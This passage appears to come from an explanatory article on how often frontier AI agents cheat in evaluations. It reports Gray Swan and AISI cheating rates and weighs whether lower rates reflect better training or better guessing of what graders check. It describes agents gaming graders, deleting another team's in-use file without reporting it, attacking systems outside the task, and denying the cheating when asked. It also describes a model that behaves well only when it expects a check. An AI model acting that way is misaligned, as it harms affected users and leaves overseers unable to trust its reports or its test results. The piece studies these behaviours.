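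The motivation of such a model is also hard to identify. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as a model that aims for a high reward on the current attempt, and argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible. Some of them would produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards.

### How often current models cheat

The newest models cheat much less on some tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheated. The rates below are a selection from its results for 20 models. Those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 are from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

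| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

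Cheating here includes more than fooling a scoring program. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The small differences in the table mean little. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, and cheating in one run out of five on a single scenario is enough to raise the average to 0.8%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

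Older results from a different kind of task are less encouraging. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the capability evaluations run by the UK's AI Security Institute. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety evaluation report"), lists the rates for five models on its cybersecurity tasks:

| Model | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
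| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The three OpenAI models, each with 475 attempts, show no clear trend, since differences of this size could easily be chance. Cheating included searching the internet for existing solutions and attacking systems outside the task. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), most of the models would not admit it when asked. The purpose of a cybersecurity task is to look for weaknesses, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for office work and can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's.

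### Better targets or better guesses?

The best evidence of a decline comes from within Gray Swan's test, where Claude's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, also did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google uses the name "Flash" for its smaller and cheaper models, so the difference could reflect size as well as age.

One reading is that developers have improved the training target by repairing flawed tasks, penalizing hacks and training models to care about what the user meant. AISI's view supports this. It thinks that how much a model cheats depends largely on the techniques used to train it, including alignment training, and not only on how capable it is. Gray Swan also keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't train models on them directly.

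The other reading is that models have become better at predicting what graders check. Private scenarios don't rule this out, because a model may identify a new scenario as a likely test. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of tasks when it predicts no check and never when it predicts one. If it predicts a check in 96% of the test runs, its measured cheating rate is 0.04 × 20%, or 0.8%, the same as the best score in the table.

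Training that penalizes hacks whenever the grader detects them could produce either kind of model, since both earn the same reward. The o3 experiment gives the second reading some empirical support. But that run had no safety training, while the models in Gray Swan's table did, and a model can avoid deleting another team's file just by paying attention to what people want.

Both readings are probably partly true, and a lower score on the same kind of test can't show how much each contributes. Developers could help separate the two by applying Højmark and colleagues' method to versions of a model saved before and after the training that reduced its cheating. If the training gave the model better targets, the later version should side with the user more often when it believes the grader wants something else. It should side with the grader at least as often as before if the training instead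 made its guesses better.
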